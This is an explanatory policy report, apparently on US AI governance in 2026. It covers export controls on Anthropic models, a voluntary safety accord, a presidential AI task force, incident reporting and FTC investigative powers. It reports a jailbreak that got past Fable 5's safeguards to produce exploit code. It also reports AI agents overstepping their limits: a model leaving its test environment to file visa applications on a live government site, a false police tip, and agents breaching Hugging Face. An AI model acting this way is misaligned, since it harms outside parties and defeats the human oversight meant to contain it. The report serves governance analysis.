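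On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Weeks earlier, AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a test it had seen. It is harder to see why the government needs to hide the procedure, including what a company can expect after it hands over a model.

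### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

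The dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to press accounts relayed by The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials consulted the NSA about the findings and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to doing so, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

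Anthropic received the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick gave the company 90 minutes, according to *License to Model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer. The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The bureau has used such letters fairly often to stop semiconductors and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

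Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Citing a Reuters story, Kim (2026) reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Lutnick said he was worried military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

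The restriction also required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could apply through the bureau's online portal and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The requirement would last until the bureau sent another letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

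The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If that is right, Fable 5 gave attackers little that they could not already get from other models.

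Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and stood to benefit from this result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view that the government had overstated the danger. The government has not published a technical argument in response.

CAISI could have given the public an independent answer. It seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, this had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among people the president listened to, including Bessent, David Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. After the order, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and a new version. Anthropic says the researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the original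 safeguards, the government's own testers had doubts about the reason for the order. But the claim comes from Anthropic, and CAISI was not publishing its assessments.

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. This exemption covered only Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* observed that his second letter did little to justify having used export controls. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the restrictions lasted 18 days. Bessent and Wiles had pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

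By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Export controls were written for things that leave the country, but when someone abroad queries Fable 5, the model stays where it is. The legal argument is mostly about whether the model's answer can count as an export.

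In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the model's weights fit export law most clearly, because they are the technology itself. However, Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them. The company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

Commerce therefore needed a legal theory that covered ordinary use of the model. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model counts as a release, because the user doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code. It also notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

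Commerce could answer that access gradually gives away the technology, because a foreign lab can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs do this. The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

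Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberweapon, might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models, regardless of what anyone asked them. To justify that, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers, and that argument depends on the disputed jailbreak.

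Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before the letter was public, called the authority "facially plausible". Lawyers who had read the letter were more doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still on the bureau's website, in which the bureau had said remote use of software is not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the bureau lacked the power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

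Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, had complied and negotiated.

### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It received no letter, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman's announcement, which began "Bad news". OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

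On 8 July, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. No statute required OpenAI to wait, and the executive order, then five weeks old, expressly ruled out authorising such a requirement. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the two restrictions side by side.

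### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these episodes and the secret framework amount to a licensing system in which the administration decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without a law authorizing it to do so. It considers the system voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen when they refuse a request. It also says a president could abuse the system, for example by treating one political party's national committee, but not the other's, as a trusted partner before an election.

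Libertarians and conservatives have also objected. A writer for the Cato Institute judges the order by basic requirements of the rule of law, including that people can know the rules in advance and adjust their conduct to them. Anthropic could do neither, because the rule arrived in a private letter three days after the launch. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work when officials can track physical goods by serial number, and that software has no comparable point of control.

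Rozenshtein reconstructs the government's defence from statements by Sacks. On this account, the government acted in an emergency, after a credible partner had shown that the safeguards on a publicly available model could be bypassed and Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. If he was right about the danger, waiting for Congress would have been reckless, and publishing the evidence might have taught others the technique. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

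Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but it objects to the way this was done and wants "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides therefore disagree only about whether Lutnick had the power to stop a release in June and whether he had good enough evidence to use it.

The charge that this amounts to licensing is partly right. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days, and OpenAI held back a launch until officials were satisfied. The executive order's clause disclaiming licensing power did not prevent this, because it applies only to the order's own section on frontier models, and Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute. But in an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what they have to prove and can usually appeal. Neither company had a published standard to meet, so both bore the burden of licensing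 without its main benefit, which is knowing what is required.

The suspicion that the government was retaliating against Anthropic is harder to assess. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against the idea that officials cared only about Anthropic. But OpenAI was able to discuss its launch beforehand, while Anthropic had its product shut down after release.

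Just Security suggests that Commerce may have had few alternatives, because unless the government accepts broader safety regulation, the department can do little except send private orders to individual companies. Mayer Brown describes a middle course within existing law, in which Commerce would publish a control naming the technical capabilities that worry it. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, but it would still be unclear whether remote use counts as an export.

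Officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, and they did not ask Anthropic for any documents in the letter. Still, the pressure seems to have gained the government some access. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised it expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and a large allocation of computing power. Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not present them as conditions for lifting the order. They remain voluntary, though bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory.

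## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, three months after the administration lifted export controls on Anthropic, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies voluntarily promised to set up safety controls and hire outside auditors. Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It faced its first test that same week, when Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. The Force declared that AI companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, but it announced no penalty for those that don't.

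### One page and six companies

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as one page of text and a page of signatures, with no new regulatory requirements. Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

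The accord has four commitments, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The broadcaster CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for the commitments.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
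| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

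The promise about internal controls applies "during training and deployment", so unlike CAISI's testing agreements, it clearly extends to models that a company never releases. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and commits companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The accord doesn't set the audit criteria or the auditor's level of access, and both affect how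 much an audit can establish.

The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them or send them to the government. It sets no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor, ignores its auditor or drops out. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The FTC might bring a deception claim against a company that falsely claimed publicly to comply, but it would do so under consumer protection law that predates the accord. The signatories acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would carry them out either way.

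The December dates at least make the promises easier to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which thought the meeting "adds heft" to what it still called a nonbinding agreement. But companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditor may at first have little that is settled to test. The board committee's first review is due by the same day as those standards, and for that review the directors will probably have to rely mostly on what the company's own staff tell them.

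OpenAI may think it has already done its part on auditors, since it presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as fulfilling the accord.

### Who sits on the Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group is separate from the Justice Department's AI task force and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that manages the federal workforce. Kupor used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

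No statute gives the Force powers of its own. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes it as "a group of advisers". Its members keep the powers of their own offices. For example, the FTC can compel companies to produce documents, and the Pentagon can decide whose models it buys. To read a lab's logs against the lab's wishes, the Force would need an agency with the legal power to demand them.

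The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. The trade publication MeriTalk says the Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations but mentions only its creation on 4 October, which would make the deadline 1 February.

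The members divided up the work at that meeting. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord, and Michael is designing a system for labs to report incidents. According to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*, the Force also plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection among the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies.

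The Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, is a critic of licensing, so the report seems unlikely to recommend it. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

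### Twenty visa applications

The Force dealt with its first incident before it adopted its charter. Anthropic had been testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

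Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites a State Department official who said the model filed one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic notified the State Department on Thursday 8 October, and the next day it published a report confirming several incidents without naming the systems involved.

Another of the incidents was arguably worse. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained that the company had taken about two months to detect and report the incident.

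The State Department already had the applications and the police already had the tip, but apparently neither knew that an AI model was responsible until Anthropic contacted them. Officials with the right to read Anthropic's logs might have found out sooner if they had known to look. But Anthropic had access to every log and still took about two months to notice the tip, so a right of inspection would not have guaranteed prompt discovery.

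The Force responded on 9 October in a statement to Axios, saying that companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and that this was a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. According to Aydogan, the statement mentioned no enforcement mechanism or penalty for companies that failed to comply. The following week the Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or a refusal to take responsibility.

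In an interview reported by MeriTalk, Clayton later said that Force officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and stop it happening again. The instructions were sensible, but they left Anthropic to investigate itself, and the company told the Force that the activity had ceased.

In the same interview, on 17 October, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. On 9 October, however, the Force had described reporting as an existing obligation. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "mandatory" meant something less than a legal duty in the earlier one.

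### The reporting channel and the voluntary practices

Michael's task is to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at the labs. On 12 November he told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting, which suggests they were not finished. Until they are, a lab that wants to obey has to guess which events count, how soon "immediately" is and how much detail to provide. Some labs may also be wary of Michael's department, the Pentagon. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and a candid report on a failed safeguard could be useful to officials who already distrust the company.

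NIST, the NSA and CISA have gone further in defining what to report. On 16 October, a day after the Force's first meeting, they published the ten voluntary practices that CAISI helped write for incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov groups them into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

The guidance centres on what it calls a "super intelligence control incident", in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. As Hoefer explains, an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its data is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself.

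Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like such an incident. Nobody had hacked the model, and it left the practice environment it was supposed to stay in. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would fall outside the definition, because a person was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Michael's channel is meant to take reports of jailbreaks too, so it covers more than the guidance does.

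The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. It sets up channels for sharing them with the three agencies. If OpenAI had reported its agents' misbehaviour in May as incidents or near-misses, federal officials could have asked about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

This definition provides much of what Arnold and Llerena wanted when they criticised the state laws, under which most kinds of reportable event require serious harm. Officials would hear about failures of control while they were still harmless. But the three agencies can only recommend the definition, while the narrower ones in California, New York and Illinois are legally binding.

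Under the practices, companies should respond to an incident by preserving the evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, finding the root cause and strengthening their controls before restarting. OpenAI did almost the opposite in early July, when it inadvertently wiped its agents' messages and resumed testing. A lab that followed the practices would have much better records for an outside investigator, but the guidance gives no outsider the right to read them.

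### Who would get relief from liability

Companies have a reason to keep such records to themselves. A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use it to establish what the company knew and when. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has therefore recommended that governments look for ways to encourage candid, early reporting, including of near-misses.

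In November the Force proposed some legal relief, but press accounts disagree about who would receive it. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes the Force directly. It encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies hit by cyberattacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences. The Force said "the cybersecurity risk environment has changed" for organisations whose protections were reasonable a short time ago.

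In a similar statement reported by CNA, the administration said that members at the 12 November meeting discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Bloomberg's account differs, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report on it in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. Agencies would limit liability for 12 months and possibly longer. Bloomberg saw this as a move from threats to incentives, because the same task force had warned AI developers of unspecified consequences a month earlier.

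The Force's own words and the administration's statement are stronger evidence than an anonymous official's account relayed through two outlets. On that evidence, the relief is for victims. Hugging Face might qualify because AI agents broke into its systems, but OpenAI would not qualify on the grounds that it ran the agents. The official may have been describing a broader plan, or may have meant AI companies that are themselves attacked.

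This is advice to federal agencies, so it would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Companies may also lose some existing protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The act shields certain defensive monitoring from wiretapping and surveillance rules.

### What "mandatory" means without a statute

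A company has a legal duty to report an incident if a statute, a rule made under a statute or a contract requires it. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report, and Trump could try the same thing as long as Congress keeps that act in force. His June executive order disclaims any power to create licences, preclearance or permits, but does not rule out a duty to report. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR story about the order, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that any regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress.

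The Force has relied on warnings instead. In practice, "mandatory" seems to mean that a lab that doesn't report risks angering officials who have other ways to hurt it. The threat is credible, since in June Commerce got Anthropic to take two models offline within hours. The Pentagon's dispute with the company shows that the government can also use its position as a customer, which gives labs hoping for federal contracts good reason to cooperate.

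But pressure works only on a company that expects officials to find out. CNA notes that OpenAI and other AI firms have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. An unwritten duty is also unfair to the companies, which cannot tell in advance whether they have met it and have no obvious way to contest a finding that they haven't.

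The administration answers that existing law already makes developers responsible. Clayton said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and he rejected the idea that a company could blame an autonomous system: "If your product does that, you are responsible." In The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, Kupor said the Force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to apply existing criminal and civil laws. The SEC may soon matter more, because Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public and will have to tell investors about its risks.

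Legal experts doubt that these laws fit, since legislators and courts did not develop anti-hacking and product liability law with AI models in mind. Anti-hacking law is mainly aimed at people who break in deliberately, but in the case of the visa applications, nobody at Anthropic had told the model to use the live form, which was open to the public anyway. Product liability usually requires an injury, and the State Department threw out the applications before they did any damage. Existing law might work well after a disaster, but it gives officials much less to act on when a model has only shown that it can escape a test.

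Kupor has also said that the government will check companies' claims for itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. But the accord gives officials no right to see an auditor's report or the logs behind it. They would have to ask the company for them, or find an agency with a legal basis for demanding them.

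The administration also argues that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. Trump has rejected stricter rules, saying they would weaken the country in its competition with China. In May he put off signing the executive order on testing for the same reason, even though the testing was voluntary. Kupor says there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop rivals from advancing if American labs slowed down.

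This is a reasonable objection to a licence, which could delay a launch for months. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to report incidents or a right to read logs, because a lab can keep training while an official reads. Inspection would still take staff time and create a risk that secrets leak. But Clayton wants the government to stay informed at each step without holding developers back, and a power to inspect labs without stopping their work would fit that aim fairly well.

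## Federal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Super Intelligence Force cannot make a lab hand over its records, but the FTC can, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the force's leaders. On 30 September 2026, the day after Trump and the companies signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it served both labs with civil investigative demands, which let an agency compel evidence before deciding whether to sue. The Justice Department, the SEC and Congress can also compel evidence, each for its own purposes.

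### The FTC's inquiry

An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to give details, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the investigation covered the whole industry and included METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Reuters called the investigation the first official American enforcement step over AI agents that escape control.

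The FTC's inquiry may have begun before the breach. A person with knowledge of it told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July. The same person expected the inquiry to look at harm from rogue AI systems. It isn't clear whether that was the FTC's concern from the start, since the same laws also cover misuse of customers' data and exaggerated claims about a product.

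The FTC sent its demands on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC is requesting documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The source added that the FTC planned to compel top executives to testify and would later send demands to other AI organisations.

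The FTC reportedly wants to question METR's researchers, among others. They have seen information that OpenAI did not let them publish, and their private report on the breach quotes far more of the agents' reasoning than the public one. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from complying with a civil investigative demand, so the FTC could seek the private report directly from METR. But labs may show evaluators less if they expect a regulator to obtain the evaluators' notes.

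On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic had just warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is thin, because OpenAI received a demand of similar length and the FTC has not said who else must testify. Infobae reported that by 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either lab and no date for the testimony.

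### What counts as a violation

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

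The law firm Mogin Law suggests in the National Law Review that a developer might act unfairly by releasing or poorly containing an AI agent that could foreseeably carry out cyberattacks, or deceptively by overstating how well its safeguards worked.

Deception looks easier to prove than unfairness because the FTC can compare a company's marketing with its internal test results. AI companies should expect regulators to make this comparison, according to a July article in the National Law Review. Unfairness requires an injury to consumers, and the recent incidents don't fit that requirement well. Hugging Face is a business that OpenAI's agents attacked from outside, and the State Department, which received Anthropic's visa applications, is not a consumer.

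Ferguson has tried to keep the question of responsibility simple, saying in September that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. This is only partly true of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had told its agents to complete a hacking test but meant the test to stay inside a closed environment. Still, his approach would prevent a company from escaping liability by blaming its model.

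### Studies without a suspect

Section 6(b) of the same act lets the FTC require companies to answer written questions about their business and practices, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In January 2024 it used compulsory orders to question OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft about the cloud companies' investments in AI startups, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*. FTC staff published their findings a year later.

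More recent orders better show how far such questions can reach. On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. They have 45 days to answer, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The orders define documents to include chats, direct messages, files on employees' own devices and material in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC said it had learned nothing about actual pricing decisions from an earlier pricing study because it had questioned only consultancies, not the companies that set the prices.

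The FTC could send similar orders to frontier developers. Section 6(b) allows it to demand annual as well as special reports, so it could ask every lab each year how often its agents had broken out of a test, without needing a new law. Asking ten or more companies the same questions would normally require clearance from the White House budget office, but there are probably fewer than ten frontier developers. However, the companies would write the reports themselves. The FTC could ask for supporting documents, but it would have to know enough about a lab's systems to notice what was missing.

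### From service to a court order

A civil investigative demand is a stronger tool for testing a company's account, because it can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony. A demand like the one OpenAI received moves through six stages.

1. **Service.** The commission passes a resolution authorising compulsory process, and a commissioner signs the demand. The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the relevant law, and describe the documents clearly enough for the company to find them.

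2. **Preservation.** The company now has to keep relevant records. Destroying them to obstruct the inquiry is a crime. This would have mattered in early July, when OpenAI inadvertently wiped its agents' messages.

3. **Negotiation.** Under FTC rules the company's lawyers must meet the agency's staff within 14 days. They discuss whose files to search, which search terms to use and what to deliver first. The company knows its own logging systems and the FTC's staff may not, so a lot depends on how well they question it. They can agree to narrow the demand or extend the deadline.

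4. **A petition to limit or quash.** The company has 20 days, or until the deadline for its answers if that is sooner, to object that the demand is too vague, too burdensome or outside the FTC's authority. The commission itself rules on the petition, and it usually refuses. Petitions normally become public, which gives a company with an embarrassing incident a reason to settle its objections privately.

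5. **Production.** The company searches its own files, hands over what it finds and certifies under oath that its response is complete. Witnesses testify under oath in private, with a lawyer beside them.

6. **Enforcement.** If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that defies the court's order can be held in contempt. Courts generally enforce demands that are relevant to a lawful inquiry and not unreasonably burdensome, but a determined company can use the process to gain time.

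Companies can withhold confidential legal advice, but they have to list what they withhold. The National Law Review article recommends that AI companies carry out a "privileged AI risk assessment", which lawyers direct so that it stays confidential. Logs and test results would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read them. But investigators might not see the company's most candid discussion of what the logs meant, which could matter a great deal for AI safety.

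### What a demand can reach

The FTC's investigative powers clearly cover logs. It could ask OpenAI for every transcript from the July test, including those that the outside investigators never received, and for the training records that their agreement excluded. It could also ask why the May warnings did not reach the people handling the incident in July, and question those people under oath. An evaluator inside a lab can interview staff but cannot make them answer.

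Whether the FTC could demand model weights is less certain. The law covers electronic records and "tangible things", so the FTC could conceivably demand a drive containing the weights. A lab would object that moving them created a serious security risk, and the FTC would need expensive hardware to run the model. The FTC would also struggle to argue that a power to collect existing evidence lets it order a new experiment.

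The FTC gets no continuing access. A demand covers specified material from a specified period, so investigators may have to issue another to learn what happened later. A demand also doesn't let them enter a lab and inspect it. Section 9 of the act comes closer to a right of access, but it applies only to the documents of companies the FTC is already investigating or suing.

The FTC is also limited by subject matter. Whether an unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen may be the most important question about it, but a dangerous capability is not by itself unfair or deceptive to consumers. The FTC has a better basis for asking if the company has told the public that the model is safe. A lab that publishes detailed safety claims therefore gives investigators more to check than a lab that says nothing, although state laws require large developers to disclose some information.

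The FTC generally has to keep what it collects confidential. The public might learn little unless the commission sues, settles or publishes a report.

### Grand juries and search warrants

The Justice Department can investigate crimes through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. Prosecutors use its subpoenas to obtain documents and testimony, and they don't need probable cause to begin. The proceedings are secret, so a lab could be handing over logs without outsiders knowing.

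Federal agents with a search warrant can also enter a building without its owner's consent. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is there. The warrant must specify the place and what the agents may take, but the owner need not be a suspect. Agents could therefore search a cloud company's data centre for evidence about a lab that rents the company's computers. They could arrive unannounced and copy storage drives without relying on the lab to choose the files.

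It isn't obvious what crime prosecutors would cite after an incident like those of 2026, since nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic deliberately sent agents into outside systems. They would have a stronger case if employees had lied to federal officials or destroyed evidence. Trump's June executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers, which fits a criminal using Claude better than Anthropic losing control of a test.

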